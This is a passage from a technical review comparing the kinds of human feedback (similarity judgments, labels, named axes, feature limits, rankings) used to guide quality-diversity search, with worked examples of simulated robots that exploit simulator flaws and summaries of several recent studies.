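Learned measures may be easier to exploit than hand-written ones in some respects. A hand-written descriptor such as the position of an arm's tip means the same thing for every arm, even ones nobody has seen before. A projection fitted to human judgments may not keep its meaning outside the range of its examples. The advantage of QDHF is that people can revise the measure without explaining what was wrong with it, but only as long as they keep answering questions.

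The amount of search also matters. A language model that chooses between a few tasks described in words has few chances to pick one that merely sounds interesting. QDHF's image search can vary 16,384 numbers, so it can reach many more unusual solutions. A learned measure that sorts a small collection well may fail when a long search tries to fill every cell.

### A walker that slides on its back

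Suppose the quality score for a simulated robot is speed, and a flaw in the simulated floor lets the robot slide on its back at 5 metres a second. The best walking gait reaches 3 metres a second. An ordinary optimiser would return only the sliding robot.

Similarity judgments would handle this better in one respect. A judge would say that two walking gaits are more like each other than like sliding, so training would move the slider away from the walkers. The slider would occupy its own cell and could not displace them. A person browsing the archive would soon find it and discover the flaw in the floor.

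But the same separation preserves the slider. With no walkers to compete against, it would stay even if it moved at only 1 metre a second. MAP-Elites would also use it as a parent, and its offspring might slide with one leg raised or in a curve. A judge could rightly call these different, and each would get its own cell. If sliders filled 30 of 1,500 occupied cells, about 2 per cent of new solutions would be variations on sliding.

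The judge is asked only what resembles what, and so has no way to object to the sliders. Removing them requires changing the simulator or the quality score, for example by giving a score of zero when the robot's back touches the floor. That rule is easy to write once somebody has seen a slider, so the archive is useful for finding mistakes in the quality score. Until somebody makes such a change, the sliders add to coverage and to the QD score.

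An exploit that the judge cannot see is more dangerous. Suppose a robot gains energy by vibrating its foot against the floor too quickly for a video to show. It looks like an ordinary walker but moves at 3.5 metres a second instead of 3. The judge calls the two gaits alike, so they share a cell and the faster, vibrating robot replaces the ordinary one. Even if the features record the vibration, nothing in training favours giving it weight, because it does not help predict the judge's answers.

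The same trick could work for shuffling, prancing and hopping. A vibrating version of each gait would gradually replace the ordinary one, and the QD score would rise while the archive looked just as varied to the judge. The gaits might all fail on a real robot. More similarity judgments from the same videos would not reveal this, but measuring the robots' energy use or running them in a second simulator could.

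## Would labels or named axes capture people's knowledge better?

A judge who can only answer similarity questions can't object to a robot that slides on its back. Other kinds of questions let people express more, including that they don't want a behaviour at all, but some of these questions require people to know more before they start.

### Labelling kinds of behaviour

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) use human labels to guide *skill discovery*, a branch of reinforcement learning in which a robot learns a repertoire of behaviours without a set task. A person watches a short stretch of movement and either marks it irrelevant or gives it a label such as "running" or "backflip". A network learns to predict these labels. Training then divides the repertoire equally among the relevant labels and rewards the robot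 when the network's prediction matches the intended label. A separate reward, which doesn't use human feedback, encourages the movements to differ from one another.

Earlier methods asked for preferences. When there are several kinds of behaviour, such a question has to name one of them first, for example "which of these two is better running?" Hussonnois and colleagues count the answer as informative only if one movement is of the named kind and the other is not. They count a label as informative if it names any relevant kind. Let |C| be the number of kinds, including one for everything irrelevant, and let p be the chance that a randomly chosen movement is irrelevant. If the relevant kinds are equally common, the chances of an informative answer are

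label: 1 − p

preference: q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/(|C| − 1)

If half of all movements are irrelevant, a label is informative 50 per cent of the time, however many relevant kinds there are. The chance that a preference answer is informative falls roughly as 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of relevant kinds, from 19 per cent with two kinds to 3 per cent with 16.

But the constant can be very low. When Hussonnois and colleagues chose movements at random, only 15 per cent of the labels on one simulated robot and 2 per cent on another named a relevant kind. They raised the share above half on every robot by using the network's current predictions to choose movements that were probably relevant. The total number of labels needed can also grow under the proposition. Someone who wants 25 examples of each kind needs twice as many labels when the number of kinds doubles.

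The proposition does not cover triplet questions, which name no kind in advance. If a judge notices only each movement's kind, a triplet has a clear answer when exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is the same kind as x₁. With K equally common kinds, the chance of this is 2(1/K)(1 − 1/K), which is 50 per cent for two kinds and 12 per cent for 16. But triplets of three different kinds can be informative too, because most people would say that walking is more like running than like a backflip, a comparison that labels cannot record.

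Labelling takes little effort because each label can be compared with all the others. Suppose someone labels 400 movements, 100 of each of four kinds, and would always judge two movements of the same kind more alike than two of different kinds. The answers to about 12 million of the 32 million possible triplet questions can then be worked out from the labels. The other 20 million include questions about which of two runs is more like a third, and those answers are necessary for an archive with many cells for running.

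### How well labels worked

Hussonnois and colleagues first tested labels on a point moving around a circular room, where each relevant behaviour was travelling to a particular sector. Simulated judges gave up to 1,400 answers. The preference-based method covered the sectors much less well when there were four or more, while the label-based method covered them fairly evenly even with 16.

On four simulated robots, the label-based method generally did better than the other methods, although its lead over the preference-based method was clear only after further training on each task. Even with as few as 40 labels, it did better than a method without human feedback. But the relevant kinds were the same tasks that Hussonnois and colleagues used for scoring, so the labels contained information about what the test would reward. A person who doesn't yet know which behaviours will be useful could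 not provide that information.

In a small human trial, members of the research team gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or one every three seconds, for the circular room with four sectors. Each movement appeared as a still picture of its path. Labelling a gait would take longer, though a person would watch only one clip, not the three in a triplet question. The team's labels differed from the simulated judge's 30 per cent of the time, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, but the resulting repertoires looked similar.

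People in this trial could add new kinds as they went, up to a fixed maximum, and could change earlier labels, so they did not need a complete list at the start. They still had to recognise a kind when they saw one and decide whether it mattered.

### What "irrelevant" adds

If people could label sliding robots as irrelevant, a network trained on those labels could keep such robots out of the archive or lower their quality scores.

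Labels also avoid exaggerating differences that nobody cares about, because a person can call several gaits "walking" without having to say which two are more alike.

People can label a movement "irrelevant" too early, because an awkward movement may be a stepping stone to a good one. Hussonnois and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the robot explore before anyone gives labels, then increasing the weight on relevance as labels accumulate. People also cannot label a flaw they cannot see, so they would still accept the robot that gains speed by vibrating its foot as a walker.

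### Axes written in words

Labels sort solutions into kinds but do not order them. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) get an ordered axis by asking a language model a question about each text, such as whether a story is romance or horror. The story's position on the axis is the probability the model gives to one answer over the other. A second question, about whether the ending is happy or tragic, adds a second axis. MAP-Elites then searches for good stories across the resulting grid, and no person has to judge individual stories during the search. A user can see what each axis means and change it by rewriting the question.

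To check the model's placements, six co-authors and colleagues assigned texts to one end of the axis, the other end or neither, without knowing which method had produced each text. The model's placement matched a rater's 73 per cent of the time, as often as two raters' placements matched each other. When both raters agreed, the model's placement matched theirs 82 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent when they had chosen one of the ends rather than neither.

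This is good agreement for a model from 2023, and newer models may do better. But the raters used only three categories, while the search divided each single axis into 20 cells, and readers might see no difference between neighbouring cells. The texts were also spread along the whole axis, including both extremes, so many were easy to place.

The raters' quality scores also weaken the claim that the search produced better collections. Bradley and colleagues calculated a human QD score from the average quality of the texts in each category that a rater found. The search scored 0.772, and repeatedly giving a language model the same three examples scored 0.767, although the search had a clear lead on the model's own scores. With only three categories, the human score could not measure finer variety.

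The search also varies results only along axes that somebody has named. When the axis ran from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician, many of the results concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which Bradley and colleagues note a writer would naturally care about. A language model could suggest further axes, but then its output, rather than the user's judgment, would determine which differences count.

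### Using several named descriptors at once

A designer who is unsure which axes matter can use several sets. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, a language model proposes four moments in a movement and four quantities to measure, which combine into 16 descriptors, such as the gripper's position when it first touches a mug. Each descriptor has its own grid, and a new solution competes for a place in every grid.

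Separate grids also keep the number of cells manageable. With 50 steps along each axis, three two-axis grids have 7,500 cells in total, far fewer than a single six-axis grid. But the separate grids don't guarantee a solution for every combination of all six properties.

The table shows how many different successful movements each search found, according to the expert's descriptor.

| Task | One expert descriptor | One descriptor from the model | Several descriptors from the model |
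| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a mug | 6 | 141 | 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 | 97 | 334 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 110 | 138 | 141 |

The expert's search did worse even on the expert's own axes because it produced few successes to breed from. According to the paper, it should catch up in longer runs. No search used several expert descriptors, so we also can't tell how much of the gain comes from the language model and how much from using several grids. The results show that readable axes can guide a search well, but not that people would value the variety, because no people judged the movements.

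### Can people name what they want to vary?

Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, found that people can often say which differences between pictures matter. Of the eight people they interviewed, five mentioned wanting to vary style, and five mentioned colour. The case for similarity questions rests on the assumption that people often can't name the differences that matter.

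In the program Varif.ai, the user names an attribute, such as the colour of a car. A language model suggests values, CLIP sorts the existing pictures by value, and a chart shows how many pictures have each one. The user can edit the values and change their proportions. The program then adds values to the text prompt in those proportions and generates new pictures. It does not use quality-diversity search, but its attributes could serve as an archive's axes.

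Twenty people used Varif.ai to make varied pictures of doctors, birds or cars. Michelessa and colleagues measured variety by how far the pictures' CLIP features spread from their average. The spread was 0.35 for the original pictures, 0.45 when people could only rewrite the prompt and 0.65 with Varif.ai. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers told people which attributes to vary. That task always came after the open-ended one, so practice may explain part of the rise. Still, one participant said they had not thought of changing the background behind the doctors, and another wanted different types of car but did not know how to say so.

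GPT-4o, a language model that wrote varied prompts without a user's help, produced a wider spread than most participants. But on the attributes participants chose most often, its pictures were generally further from an even spread than Varif.ai's. A search can therefore produce a lot of variety without producing the kind people want. Participants had a few attributes in common but otherwise chose very different ones, so one person's named axes may not suit another.

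Named axes are easier to correct than learned ones. One user asked for different colours, saw that they might apply to the background, and fixed the problem by changing "color" to "building color". With axes learned from similarity, the user would have to answer more questions and hope that the next fit separated the building from its background. But the program may still measure a named axis wrongly. Varif.ai kept classifying frogs of other colours as green, perhaps because of the grass around them.

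Naming an axis takes a few words, and the pilot by Albuquerque and colleagues showed that it also makes people's judgments more reliable. But to name an axis, someone must already know which differences matter, and similarity questions were meant to remove that requirement.

### Steering the search directly

People can also guide a search without defining its axes. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) lets the user set limits on an easily understood feature, such as requiring dark areas to cover 30 to 40 per cent of a picture. The program picks a random target in the descriptor space, finds the earlier pattern closest to it and slightly changes that pattern's settings. In half of its attempts, it considers only earlier patterns within the user's limits. If the user changes the limits, the program reclassifies everything it has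 found and continues the search.

They tested this on Gray-Scott, a simulation of two reacting chemicals, and Lenia, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. The share of new patterns within the limits rose from 5.6 to 13.7 per cent on Gray-Scott and from 11.0 to 19.5 per cent on Lenia, with little loss of overall variety. The limits were fixed in advance and no users took part, so the tests do not show how well people can choose limits. Morel and colleagues acknowledge that some interests do not fit explicit limits and suggest that users could label examples as inside or outside the region instead.

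This kind of steering determines which region the search concentrates on, while the descriptor still determines which differences count within it. Ranking goes further and leads the user towards a single favourite. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people rank three robot motions at a time by preference. The method, CMA-ES-IG, draws candidates from a cloud of points in a learned space of motions and moves the cloud towards those that people rank highest. Candidates drawn this way often look too similar to rank, so the method sorts a larger number into three groups and shows the motion at the centre of each.

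Fourteen university students used this method and two others to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. One alternative used the same moving cloud without grouping, and the other chose the questions expected to reveal the most about the user's preferences.

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | Without grouping | Most informative questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
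| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall ranking (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The most informative questions ranked last overall, probably because the motions did not visibly improve. Efficient questions are of little use if people lose patience with them, and studies of similarity questions could measure whether people do. QDHF could also make its questions easier to answer by choosing the three solutions from different groups, but it would still need some close comparisons to detect near-copies.

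CMA-ES-IG needs a varied collection of motions before it starts, and Dennler and colleagues suggest making one with quality-diversity search. In one simulation, they searched a quality-diversity archive whose axes came from a neural network with random weights. The simulated user's preferences depended on those same axes, so the test does not show that a person could navigate such an archive.

### Which question suits which search?

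The table compares the five kinds of question. The numbers of answers come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the effort each kind takes.

| Question | What the person must know first | Cost | Can people read and correct the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these is more like the first? | Nothing about the axes | 200 to 10,000 answers in QDHF; 25,000 in DivHF | Hard to read; people correct it by answering more questions |
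| What kind is this, or is it irrelevant? | How to recognise the kinds that matter | 40 to 1,400 labels; about three seconds each for still pictures | Yes, but the kinds have no order |
| Where does this fall on a named axis? | Which differences matter | A few words for each axis, if a model can place the solutions | Yes, by changing the words |
| Which range do you want? | A measurable feature and a useful range | One setting, which the user can change at any time | Yes, but it does not define the axes |
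| Which do you prefer? | Nothing beyond their own taste | Repeated rankings of three motions in CMA-ES-IG | It leads to a favourite and leaves the axes as they were |

Asking people for named axes first makes sense because it takes only a few minutes. If a user wants stories that vary by genre and ending, and a model places a sample of stories on those axes where the user would, a thousand similarity judgments may add little. Checking a sample matters because a search can exploit the model's mistakes even when the axis has a clear name.

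Labels suit searches where the important differences are between kinds of solution and some kinds are unwanted. An archive could then have one cell, or one small grid, for each kind. Limits on a feature suit a user who already has a reasonable descriptor but wants more solutions from one part of the space. Rankings suit someone choosing from a finished archive.

Similarity questions are most useful when people can see differences they cannot name, or when solutions differ by degree in several ways at once. Styles of play in a video game may be like this. People may still be able to name the differences once they see them laid out, so a designer could learn a space from similarity judgments and then ask people what its directions mean.

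Suppose the learned space for a walking robot has two axes, whose orientation is arbitrary. People label 40 of its gaits as shuffling or prancing. The average position is (0.2, 0.3) for the shuffling gaits and (0.6, 0.7) for the prancing gaits, so the line between them runs at 45°. Rotating the axes by 45° makes one of them run from shuffling to prancing without changing the distance between any two gaits. The designer can then show people gaits that differ mainly along the other axis and ask what changes.

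Nobody seems to have tested this combination in a quality-diversity search, but a test would be simple. New participants would be given only the name of an axis and asked to order a set of gaits by it. If their order matched the gaits' positions along the axis, the designer could use that name as its label. If people saw a difference along the axis but could not agree on a name, the archive could still use the axis to keep gaits apart, and users could browse it by example.
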